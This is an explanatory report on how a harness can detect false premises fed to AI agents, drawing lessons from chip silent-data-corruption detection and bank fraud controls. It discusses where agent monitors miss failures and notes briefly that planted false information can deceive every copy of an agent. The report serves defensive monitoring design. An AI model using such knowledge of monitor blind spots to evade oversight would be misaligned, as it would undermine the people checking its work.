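Web pages seldom record where their information came from. If ten news sites carry the same agency report, an agent that counts them as ten confirmations has only one. Shared mistakes can help reveal a common origin when such records are missing. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The usual rate is 60%, so this overlap suggests that the models were related, although the researchers knew of no public statement saying so.

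When Yang and colleagues attached source information to false search results, agents adopted the results only slightly less often. The harness should therefore do the comparison itself instead of just showing provenance to the agent. Even separate provenance doesn't guarantee independence, since the students wrote their anti-missile programs separately and the programs still failed together.

### Facts with no second source

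A company should ask who can observe a fact directly before deciding that nobody else can confirm it. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where Advani found few false successes, the customer could check the phone. A worker near the shelf in warehouse B may be able to check the stock in two minutes, even if no database can confirm it.

Some facts have only one source. If the manager wrote "warehouse B" but meant D, only the manager knows which one was meant. The agent can ask again with more detail, for example "Warehouse B, the one in Leeds?", which gives the manager a chance to notice the mistake. Asking again won't help if the manager wrongly believes that the item is in Leeds, but that is a belief about the world, so the agent can check it against the stock records.

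An agent can't yet check a statement about the future against an observation. If a supplier promises to deliver on Friday, the agent can use the supplier's past punctuality to judge how much to trust the promise, but only delivery on Friday can confirm it. Until then, the agent can rely less on the promise, for instance by ordering part of the stock elsewhere.

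## What has silent data corruption in processors taught about detection?

Companies that run large data centres have a similar problem with their processors. In *silent data corruption*, a defective chip returns a wrong result without triggering any hardware or software alarm, and the programs that use the result carry on as usual. Operators have searched for it across hundreds of thousands of machines, so there is far more evidence on how to detect it than on how to detect an agent's false premises.

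### A file size of zero

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook (now Meta) traced a loss of data to one processor core. Before decompressing a stored file, a program calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. The calculation returned zero for some files that were not empty, so the program skipped them and they were missing from the database.

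The failures looked random because the company spread the work over many machines. Engineers from several teams logged every step until they narrowed the problem to one machine, whose system logs showed no errors. On that machine, core 59 always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵², so a test using only that input would have missed the fault.

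The decompression program did what it should do with an empty file. Like the purchasing agent, it made a mistake by responding correctly to a wrong number.

A chip has billions of transistors, and a weak one may switch too late, but only with certain inputs, temperatures or voltages. Some chips leave the factory with such defects, and others develop them with use. Data centres protect memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when a stored value has changed. Many of the circuits that do calculations have no such protection. If one of them adds two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong sum, and the code doesn't detect the error because the value hasn't changed since it was stored.

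### How common defective chips are

Meta reported in 2025 that silent data corruption affects about one device in a thousand. Random bit flips caused by radiation, the older and better-known problem, had fallen to about one fault per million devices. At Meta's rate, a training job on 10,000 chips would include about ten that can corrupt data.

Google's figures are similar. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips per million pass the manufacturer's tests despite a defect, while the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. A typical one of these produced a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours (50 days) of testing. Manufacturers usually can't afford to test each chip for more than a few minutes, so they can easily miss a fault that rare.

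The table shows how Google found the defective machines on one widely used server platform.

| How Google found the machine | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important services | 10% |

Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed, so the table doesn't rank the methods. It also leaves out machines that nobody has found yet. Mitra and colleagues write that their tests often seemed thorough because they were finding fewer and fewer defects, until further tests turned up many more. Similarly, a company whose agent monitor raises fewer alarms each month may still have many undetected failures.

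### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, usually on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. An old check for this operation uses an invariant, as the count identity for tool calls does. If **1** is a column of ones, multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row, and

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**)

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side reaches the same sums by a shorter route that never computes the product. Here is an example with one corrupted entry:

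| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Correct *AB* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| *AB* from a faulty chip | 19, 22 | 43, 58 |

1. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15.
2. Multiplying *A* by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. The rows of the faulty product add up to 41 and 101.

The second row is therefore 8 too high. A matching check on the columns gives 62 and 72 by the short route but 62 and 80 for the faulty product, so the error is in the second column. If only one entry is wrong, it must be the 58, and the correct value is 50. The count identity can't recover the true count this way.

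The check also takes little compute. Computing the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 17 million.

A checksum can miss two errors in the same row that cancel out, or small errors that disappear in rounding. Much of AI training uses bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the two ways of computing the checksum give slightly different results even on a healthy chip. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) set the alarm threshold so that about one in a million fault-free multiplications would trigger it. The check then caught 76% of single-bit flips in the bits that set a number's magnitude, and none of 600 flips in the least significant bits.

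Khosla flipped bits in finished products, so these rates describe the check, not how real chips fail. But Khosla cites a study of real faulty machines by Ma and colleagues (2025), in which a higher-precision checksum missed 14 of 15.

For agents, the more important limit is that the check doesn't detect wrong inputs. Suppose *B* should contain an 8 but somebody entered 80. The rows of the product are then 19, 166 and 43, 338, which add up to 185 and 381. The short route also gives 185 and 381 because the chip multiplied correctly, so the check passes even though the wrong input made the answer useless.

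### Sense cheaply, then verify

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built the checksum into AEGIS, a system that monitors training jobs at ByteDance. A lightweight *sensor* first checks for signs of corruption during training, then a compute-heavy *verifier* examines only the suspicious computations.

One kind of sensor is the checksum. GPUs add up products at a higher precision before rounding the result to bfloat16, and AEGIS takes its row sums from the unrounded totals. Rounding noise is much smaller there, so smaller errors are easier to detect. Another kind compares intermediate results that training software discards to save memory and recomputes later. The two versions should match to the last bit, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each.

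If a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the inputs it needs and repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It reports a fault only if the results differ. The checksum test can therefore be fairly sensitive, because a false alarm uses some idle computing time but doesn't stop the job.

AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid number in the training results. ByteDance kept the slowdown this small by running the checksums on only a sample of the protected calculations. Running the most complete checksums on all of them slowed training by an average of 2.35%.

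Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed. Its fault was in a part of the computation with no sensor. They repeated whole training tasks to look for others, but they can't rule out more. Sensors can also miss faults in the parts they cover. In *TrainSDC*, a 2026 study of corruption in training, low-overhead alarms caught 86% of corruptions that affected 100,000 numbers in a Llama model but only 43% of those that affected ten.

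An agent's harness could use the same design. In the first section's example, a monitor flags 575 of 10,000 runs, of which 80 are wrong. The harness could compare only those 575 with a second source, which would clear most of the 495 good runs before a person had to look at them. This would save 9,425 comparisons but miss the 20 wrong runs that the monitor had passed.

The design therefore works only if the sensor responds to the fault. A corrupted product changes the checksum, but the deliveries missing from both ledgers leave no usable sign in the logs. For this kind of fault, the company has to use another criterion to choose which runs get the costly check, such as how much a mistake would cost.

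### Test with the real workload

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Their temperatures, clock speeds, memory error counts and status registers looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. The errors depended on the operation, the number format and the size of the inputs. When the researchers repeated the calculation that had exposed each GPU, some GPUs produced errors every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts.

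Standard test programs found few of these devices. The best of three offline methods detected 37.5% of the defective GPUs in a comparison, so it missed more than 60%. Zheng and colleagues instead built SDCHunter, which repeats the exact training job that showed a problem, with the same model, data and order of communication between machines:

1. After a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, SDCHunter divides the machines into two halves and gives both the same data.
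2. It compares fingerprints of the values that pass between stages of the computation. Healthy halves match exactly. If they don't match and it is unclear which is wrong, a further copy on spare machines settles the question.
3. Operators remove the suspicious group of machines and resume training.
4. SDCHunter then repeats the faulty step on the suspicious group and a healthy one, and compares the intermediate results layer by layer. The first difference leads to the defective GPU.

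SDCHunter found every defective GPU in the comparison and 91% of the faults the researchers inserted. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison could include only GPUs already confirmed as defective. SDCHunter also starts only after something looks wrong, so it is better at finding the cause of a known problem than at discovering a new one.

Evidence from ordinary processors also favours testing with real programs. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) modified programs to repeat individual instructions and compare the results. On suspect servers from Google's fleet, these checks found 39% more defective machines than the final-output checks already in the same programs. Among the defective servers they analysed, only one produced errors when a test ran a single instruction on its own. The others produced errors only when running longer sequences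 of instructions, in some cases a full program.

This lesson applies well to agents. Suppose the company tests its purchasing agent with a simulated stock service written from the documentation. The simulation accepts the filter name "warehouse", and the agent passes every test, even though the real service ignores that filter.

A real stock query doesn't come with a known answer, so somebody has to count the stock on the shelf for at least some of the tests. The harness would also have to stop a repeated agent run from placing a second order, whereas repeating a calculation on a GPU changes nothing outside the GPU.

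### Keep testing after launch

Only 25% of the faults Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before deployment. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

Faulty hardware can also pass offline tests. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it then passed every offline test, but the corruption came back a month later.

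The systems around agents change, even though agents themselves don't wear out. The stock service may rename a filter in an update, or a supplier's price list may go out of date. Tests at launch can't cover these later changes.

Continuous testing can check just a sample of operations. Mitra and colleagues point out that a defective chip keeps making errors, so occasional checks will eventually expose it, though it may corrupt some data first. The stock service likewise ignores the filter on every request. If the agent makes 500 such requests a day and the harness checks a random 1% of them, the chance of catching the fault on the first day is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, if the check always works. The chance of catching a false search result that appears only once is 1%.

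Finding a persistent fault is also more valuable because fixing it prevents repeat failures. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. Similarly, a company that corrects a filter name prevents the same failure in every later run, while catching a one-off false search result protects only that run.

### Combine methods that miss different faults

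In 2022, Meta compared two ways of testing its processors. One ran tests for several minutes when a machine was out of service for maintenance, about once every 180 days. The other ran tests lasting a fraction of a second alongside normal work. The short tests found 70% of the faults within 15 days. The maintenance tests took about six months to find the same faults, but they also found another 23% that the short tests missed. Only repeated short tests found the remaining 7%.

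AEGIS needed several types of sensor for the same reason. Lei and colleagues ran it on eight machines that had previously corrupted data. No single type of sensor detected all eight machines, but the types together did. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two.

A method that works well on one kind of hardware may do badly on another. Meta's Hardware Sentinel looks for defective processor cores by analysing program errors, and Meta reports that it outperformed test-based methods by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the defective GPUs, because abnormal behaviour appeared in the logs too late.

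An LLM judge, an anomaly detector and a set of learned rules may catch different mistakes by an agent, but if all three use only the trace, they will all miss failures that don't show up in it. Replacing one of them with an occasional check of the real outcome, such as counting the stock on a shelf, would improve detection more than adding a fourth method that uses the trace.

Checks designed for one kind of fault sometimes find another. AEGIS caught a bug in ByteDance's training software that wrote data to the wrong place in memory. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, describes how hash checks added to catch faulty GPUs also exposed subtle software bugs. Comparing results can reveal unexpected kinds of fault because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause in advance.

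### When an agent receives the chip's error

In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent numbers that faulty GPUs had computed. The numbers were scores predicting whether each of 2,009 chemical compounds would block hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can make a drug dangerous. In one task, the agent, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, had to choose the 402 compounds with the highest scores for measurement. In the other, it had to decide for every compound whether it needed a laboratory test.

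The faulty GPUs changed some of these decisions. One compound dropped off the list when its score fell from 0.880 to 0.584. All 36 runs in which errors from the more severely affected type of GPU changed a decision were false-premise failures in the strict sense, because the agent had followed its instructions correctly.

In an earlier series, Yi and colleagues ran ordinary data checks, testing whether the stored files were intact and whether every probability was between 0 and 1. These checks flagged none of 16 faulty sets of predictions. Row and column checksums on the calculations flagged all 16 and raised no false alarms in eight runs on healthy hardware. Checking totals would not have helped much, because every change to the shortlist swapped one known blocker for another, so the list still contained 351 of them.

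They also tested how to repair the decisions once the agent had read the false scores. Replacing the file with a correct one fixed none of the 39 changed decisions, because the agent's message history and the files it had derived from the old scores still contained the error. Restoring a state saved before the agent read the file, then continuing with correct scores, fixed all 39. A harness that detects a false stock count should therefore correct the source and also remove the false count from the agent's context before letting the agent continue.

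Checking first uses fewer tokens. A run that received correct scores from the start used about 44,000 tokens, while going back added about 29,000 more.

Many chip errors probably have no such consequences. In a separate test on scientific literature, Yi and colleagues didn't limit the cases to those in which errors had already changed the search results. Faulty values changed the agent's citations in 5 of 382 comparisons, and repeating a fault-free run changed them in 8.

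### Why repeating an agent's run proves less

AEGIS and SDCHunter both require healthy hardware to always give the same result for the same inputs. Even for GPUs, this took considerable work. ByteDance had to make every run use the same random choices and add numbers in the same order, because the order affects how the result is rounded. Zheng and colleagues found that rerunning a training job on a different number of GPUs affected the model's prediction error more than a faulty GPU did.

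Agents vary much more between runs, because the model may word its query differently or a live service may have new data. If the purchasing agent orders 200 units in one run and 180 in the next, both decisions may be reasonable. So, unlike in SDCHunter, a difference between two runs doesn't prove there is a fault.

A harness can remove much of this variation by recording the tool results and returning the same ones in the second run. But then the purchasing agent receives the false count of 400 again and makes the same wrong decision, because the error was already in its input, like the 80 in matrix *B*. Repetition works on chips because the error arises during the calculation, so a healthy chip won't reproduce it. Vavelidou and colleagues found that even the defective chip often gives a different answer the second time, because its internal state has changed.

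Comparing several copies of a job is also safer with chips than with agents. SDCHunter relies on defective GPUs being rare and failing independently, so that at least one copy is healthy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't resolve cases where every copy has the same corruption, but consider them unlikely. Such cases are ordinary with agents, because every copy of the purchasing agent reads the same stock ledger.

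Hardware checks also have the advantage that any healthy computer can work out the correct value of *AB* from *A* and *B* alone. No harness can check an agent's count of the units in warehouse B this way, because the correct number doesn't follow from the agent's inputs and somebody has to observe it.

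## What has fraud detection taught about it?

Banks and auditors have long dealt with fraud, which often leaves records that look like ordinary business. Unlike faulty chips, which produce wrong values by accident, fraudsters plant false information on purpose and change their methods when a check blocks them.

### A real customer with a false belief

In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. The real customer logs in on the usual device, enters the right password and approves the payment, so the bank's checks of identity and access all pass. The bank carries out the instruction correctly, but the customer is mistaken about who will receive the money or what it will pay for.

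People and businesses in the UK lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. There were 248,070 confirmed cases. When a criminal instead poses as the customer, for example with stolen card details, the bank has an impostor to detect. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of such attempts.

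UK Finance divides authorised fraud into two groups, which differ in what the customer wrongly believes.

| | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Who owns the account | What the payment is for |
| Example | A house buyer sends the deposit to an account that isn't the solicitor's | An investor pays into a fund that doesn't exist |
| Losses in 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |
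| Would the account holder's name expose it? | Often | Rarely, because the money goes to the intended payee |

Redirection caused more than half of the losses in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in the last year.

Payment history is little help in detecting the second group. Victims of romance fraud made an average of 9.7 payments per case, and UK Finance notes that such frauds often start with small amounts that don't look unusual. By the time the amounts grow, the customer has paid the same person several times. If an anomaly detector counts those earlier payments as normal behaviour, its baseline includes fraudulent payments.

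### Checking the name on the account

British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee against redirection. It works like this:

1. The payer enters a name, an account number and a sort code, which identifies the bank.
2. The payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name belongs to that account.
3. The receiving bank answers with a match, a close match or no match.
4. The payer sees the result and decides whether to go ahead.

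The check compares the name the payer types, which the criminal can choose, with a second source, the account name supplied by the receiving bank. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) explains that the check runs only when the payer adds a new payee or changes the details of an old one. The regulator, which oversees British payment systems, ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it, and most of their accounts had it by July 2020. More than 320 organisations now offer the check, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. They cover over 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant payment system.

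The best evidence on its effect is in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), which compared banks that had introduced the check with firms that hadn't. It counted only the types of fraud that a name check could plausibly stop. The table shows the estimated effect on the fraud rate since the third quarter of 2020.

| Period ending | Value of fraud | Number of frauds |
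|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

Some of the early improvement probably came from fraud moving elsewhere. In late 2020, fraud fell at firms with the check and rose at firms without it. Firms without it later handled less than 5% of Faster Payments by value but received 15% to 20% of the money lost to these frauds. This movement also inflates estimates of the check's benefit. If a criminal switches from an account at a bank with the check to one at a firm without it, the first group's figures improve and the second's get worse, so the comparison shows a benefit even though the victim loses just as much.

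The regulator doesn't give a definite reason why the effect disappeared by mid-2022. Criminals may have adapted, and other changes in fraud and in banks' defences make the check's contribution hard to isolate. The regulator still decided to extend the check to about 400 more firms. It estimated that this would cost about £20 million and prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of fraud a year. It argued that the estimate of prevented fraud was too low because criminals would have fewer unprotected firms to move to.

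The check had a clearer effect on honest mistakes, since customers who mistype an account number aren't trying to avoid it, whereas fraudsters can move to another bank. In its first full year at the six banking groups, the value of payments that customers accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35%.

### Warnings that payers ignore

The weakness of a "no match" warning is that the person being deceived decides what it means. Many victims saw the warning and paid anyway. Banks told the Payment Systems Regulator that criminals gave victims a plausible explanation for the mismatch, or used accounts whose names did match. UK Finance says people who believe in an investment tend to go ahead despite warnings.

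Someone who hasn't heard a fraudster's story can judge a payment better than the customer who has. In April 2025, a bank branch employee called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and had come back because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers were waiting outside in their van, and police arrested two people on suspicion of fraud. The customers had authorised the earlier payments themselves, so a bank computer would have had little basis for flagging them.

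An agent that holds a false belief and must also interpret the warning about it is in the same position as the payer. Dip and colleagues' agents often reported a count after a warning, but a harness that withheld the count stopped nearly all wrong answers. A bank usually leaves the final decision to the customer, whose money it is. A company can be stricter with its own agent by having the harness hold any payment to a new account until a name check succeeds or an employee calls the supplier on a known number.

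Holding payments also delays honest ones. Providers of the name check told the Payment Systems Regulator that some people had abandoned transfers to real building societies and pension funds after being warned that the account couldn't be checked.

### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

Accountants have their own way of testing whether a payment has a sound basis. In *three-way matching*, a clerk or a program compares three documents before the company pays a supplier:

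| Document | Who writes it | Units | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The company's buyer | 200 | £5 |
| Goods receipt | The warehouse | 180 | |
| Invoice | The supplier | 200 | £5 |

The invoice is for 200 units at £5 each, or £1,000. The price matches the order, but the warehouse received only 180 units, so the company should pay £900 or ask where the other 20 are. It would have missed the shortfall if it had compared only the order and the invoice.

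The method relies on different people writing the documents from their own knowledge. If an agent fills in the goods receipt by copying the supplier's delivery note, without anyone counting the boxes, the company is again only comparing the supplier's claims with its own order.

Deliberate fraud can also produce three documents that agree. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The culprits created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%. The median loss was $324,000 for frauds with three or more culprits and $55,000 for those with one. This fits the idea that controls fail when people who should check each other collude, although larger groups may also attempt larger frauds.

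Even when the documents are genuine, three-way matching checks whether the company received what it ordered, not whether it needed the goods. If a false stock count leads the purchasing agent to order 200 units too early, the supplier delivers 200 and charges for 200, so the purchase order, delivery receipt and invoice all match. In the original case, where the agent should have placed an order and didn't, there are no documents to compare.

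### How workplace fraud comes to light

ACFE also asked investigators how the organisation first detected each fraud. The table shows the three most common ways and automated monitoring.

| First detected through | Share of cases | Median duration of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | Under 5% | 7 months |

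The median over all cases was also 12 months. More than half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers. These people often know something that isn't in the accounts, such as whether a delivery arrived. Users likewise found most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant.

The small share of frauds detected by automated monitoring doesn't show that it works badly, because some of the organisations may not have had it, and a program that blocks a false payment immediately may leave nothing for an investigator to report. The shorter duration also doesn't prove that monitoring would have found the other frauds sooner, because the frauds it catches may be the ones easiest to see in the data.

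More fundamentally, the sample is limited to frauds that somebody detected and a certified examiner investigated. It leaves out frauds that nobody has noticed, which may last much longer than 12 months. The examiners' estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is an opinion about the total rather than a count.

The practical lesson for companies that use agents is to make problems easy to report. In ACFE's sample, frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal way to report suspicions and 17 months in those without, though the organisations with one may also have had better controls in general. A warehouse worker who finds an empty shelf should be able to report it in a way that lets the company trace it to the agent's decision. If the worker only asks a colleague to order more, the company fills the shelf but never learns that the stock service ignores a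 filter.

### Why fraud models are hard to train and score

Even with millions of past payments to learn from, a fraud model that does well on old data may do poorly in a working bank. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Fraud is rare, and both customers' habits and criminals' methods change. Investigators also check only a few payments, and the bank has to wait for customers to complain before it learns which of the others were fraudulent.

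Authorised fraud took only about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments in the year after October 2024, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). A program that called every payment genuine would therefore be correct for about 99.99% of the money while catching no fraud. A program that wrongly stopped even 1% of genuine money would stop far more genuine money than fraudulent money.

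Labels identifying fraudulent payments also arrive late. Until a customer complains, the bank's data show the payment as genuine. Victims of investment fraud may take as long as 18 months on average to report it, according to figures Frontier Economics received from a firm that handles their claims. Some never report it, and in a January 2025 survey, only half of the victims of authorised fraud had asked for their money back.

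Late labels can reverse an apparent trend. In October 2024, the regulator began requiring payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud. Frontier Economics sorted frauds by the date they happened and found that losses in the following year were about 21% lower than in 2023. UK Finance sorts them by the date the bank closed the claim, and its total rose by 19% in 2025. The two figures also cover somewhat different payments, but Frontier Economics found they broadly agree once both use the claim date and leave out investment fraud.

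The same could happen with an agent. Suppose people discover half of its failures in the quarter they happen and half in the next, and that it had 20 failures in the quarter before the table begins.

| Quarter | Failures that happened | Failures that people discovered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 |
| Second | 100 | 70 |
| Third | 60 | 80 |

A manager who looks only at discoveries would think the agent got worse in the third quarter, when it had improved a lot. Frontier Economics dealt with this by counting only frauds that victims reported within six months, both before and after the rule changed. That makes the periods comparable but leaves out frauds that took longer to discover, so the evaluation can't show whether investment fraud fell.

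Feedback is also selective. In the first section's example, the monitor catches 80 wrong runs and misses 20 among the 9,425 unflagged runs. If employees investigate only the flagged runs, they find 80 failures, and the monitor seems to have missed none. A new model trained on these results would learn to recognise the same 80 and would treat the other 20 as good runs. To find out what the monitor misses, somebody has to check unflagged runs too, but a random sample of 500 of them would contain only about one wrong run on average, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none.

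When a bank blocks a payment, it gets no label showing whether the payment was fraudulent. Banks told the Payment Systems Regulator that they find it harder to identify frauds that a warning prevented than frauds that succeeded, because customers rarely report a payment they didn't make. A customer may also have abandoned the payment for a reason other than the warning. When a harness withholds a stock count, the company likewise doesn't learn whether the count was wrong unless somebody checks the shelf.

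An agent's error can be easier to verify than fraud. A bank often can't establish the truth about a payment until the victim realises what happened, whereas the company can send someone to count the units in warehouse B today. But a fraud victim has lost money and so has a reason to complain eventually, while a customer who finds an item out of stock may just buy it elsewhere.

### Opponents adapt and accidents don't

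Fraud can also shift to payments that an effective rule doesn't cover. The reimbursement rule excludes transfers abroad, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics regards this as possible displacement but can't tell how much of the increase the rule caused. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, though that increase began before the rule.

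Most of the false premises described so far are accidents. Checking whether the stock service ignored the filter doesn't cause the service to fail in a new way. A check that catches an accidental fault therefore keeps working until somebody changes the system, and past failures are a fair test of it. The 35% fall in misdirected payments is a better guide to what such a check can achieve than the fading effect on fraud.

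Planted false premises are closer to fraud. If the harness verifies changes to a supplier's bank details but accepts whatever a new supplier puts on an invoice, a criminal has a reason to pose as a new supplier. Past attacks are then less useful for predicting the next one, and a fall in one type of deception may only mean that attackers have switched to another. Agents may also be easier to deceive repeatedly than people, because a story that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others.

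The reimbursement rule may also show that firms monitor more when they have to pay for errors. It made the firm that receives the money responsible for half of the repayment, when receiving firms had generally paid nothing before. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size then reduced their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by more than 23%. Some of this difference may have arisen without the rule, since unusually high rates often fall somewhat by themselves, and there was no comparison group to check against. But firms told Frontier Economics that the new liability had made them invest in monitoring. Similarly, the owner of a stock service has little reason to look for ignored filters if only its users bear the losses, and a contract that made the owner liable for a share could change that.

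A company often won't know at first whether a false premise was an accident or a deception, so it helps to choose checks that work for both. If employees count the shelf in warehouse B every Friday, they will find deliveries that the scanner missed, but a thief who knows the schedule can put the goods back on Thursday. Counting on random days catches both problems, and ACFE lists surprise audits among the controls associated with lower losses and faster detection.

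## How should the checks be combined and tested?

Counting the stock on the shelves on random days can reveal any kind of stock error, but it is slow and can't recover a payment that has already gone to a thief. The purchasing agent therefore needs several checks, each at a point where it can still prevent or undo the harm. The arrangement below is inferred from evidence on the individual checks, and no published trial seems to have tested it as a whole.

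There is no standard to follow instead. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that NIST, the American standards institute, held with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring methods, and that it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. The closest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would probably rule out letting one pay suppliers on its own.

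### Premises, checks and responses

One way to find an agent's premises is to follow a run from request to result and ask what must be true at each step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes such a chain. The agent must interpret the request correctly, the user must have the authority to make it, the outside system must carry out the action as expected, and somebody must observe the final state. For the purchasing agent, this gives at least six premises, which the table lists starting with those that would do the most harm if false.

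| Premise | Harm if false | Check | When | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stock service applies the filter | Most orders stop and shelves run empty | Accepted filter names on every request, and a second warehouse's count on 1% of requests | Before the decision | Withhold the count and call an engineer |
| The bank account belongs to the supplier | The company pays a thief | Name check and a call to a known number, for new or changed accounts | Before payment | Hold the payment |
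| The manager named the right warehouse | One item runs out, and every run repeats the mistake | The agent restates the instruction with the warehouse's town | Before the first run | Wait for the manager's answer |
| The stock record matches the shelf | One item runs out, or 200 unneeded units arrive | Deliveries minus sales | The following night | Count the shelf |
| The supplier delivered what it invoiced | The company pays for missing units | Order, goods receipt and invoice | Before payment | Pay only for what arrived |
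| The order exists exactly once | One item runs out, or 400 units arrive instead of 200 | Read the order back | Minutes after ordering | Look again before retrying |

The ranking depends on how much harm one mistake does, how many runs share the premise and whether the company can undo the result. The filter comes first because every stock decision relies on it, whereas a wrong stock record affects one item. Another company might reasonably put the bank account first.

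Checks on irreversible actions, such as payments, have to come before the action. Other checks can come later, as long as they finish while the company can still reverse the decision. If the supplier ships orders the next morning, the company can cancel one overnight. If the supplier ships within the hour, the comparison with deliveries and sales has to come before the order. A decision not to order has a deadline too. With 30 units left and 10 sales a day, the shelf will be empty in three days, so an overnight check can prevent that only if a new delivery can arrive before then.

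AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, uses a similar rule. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. This rule can miss failures caused by false premises because it sorts actions, and the purchasing agent's original failure was a decision not to act. A company that reviewed only orders would miss it, so the overnight comparison has to include items the agent decided not to order.

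AWS recommends giving the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. All of that can look right when the premise is false, so the reviewer also needs the figure from the second source. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that people start to approve everything automatically if they have to review every action.

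Reading an order back works best if the checker doesn't rely on the agent's account. *StateAct* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate computers, in which a separate checker receives only the original task and access to the machine. The checker rejects evidence that exists only in a file the agent created. The purchasing agent's checker would likewise look in the order database and ignore the agent's summary.

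The agent's own mistakes need other checks, and ordinary code can catch many of them. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, recalculated the total that each run reported and checked that the agent had made every required tool call. This caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs. A monitor trained on healthy runs caught 54% with a 17% false-alarm rate. But the code checks, like other recalculations from the trace, would pass a false stock count.

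### What the checks cost each day

Suppose the agent decides on 10,000 items a day and each item needs an order every 20 days, which makes 500 orders a day. Each day, 10 payments also go to new or changed accounts, and managers give 5 new instructions. The other figures in the table are assumptions too, and a real company should replace them with its own.

| Check | Extra queries | Cases for a person | Minutes per case | Hours |
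|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second warehouse's count | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Restated instruction | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Account name and phone call | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Deliveries minus sales | 20,000 | 40 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Order, receipt and invoice | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Reading orders back | 500 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Random audits | 0 | 50 | 5 | 4.2 |
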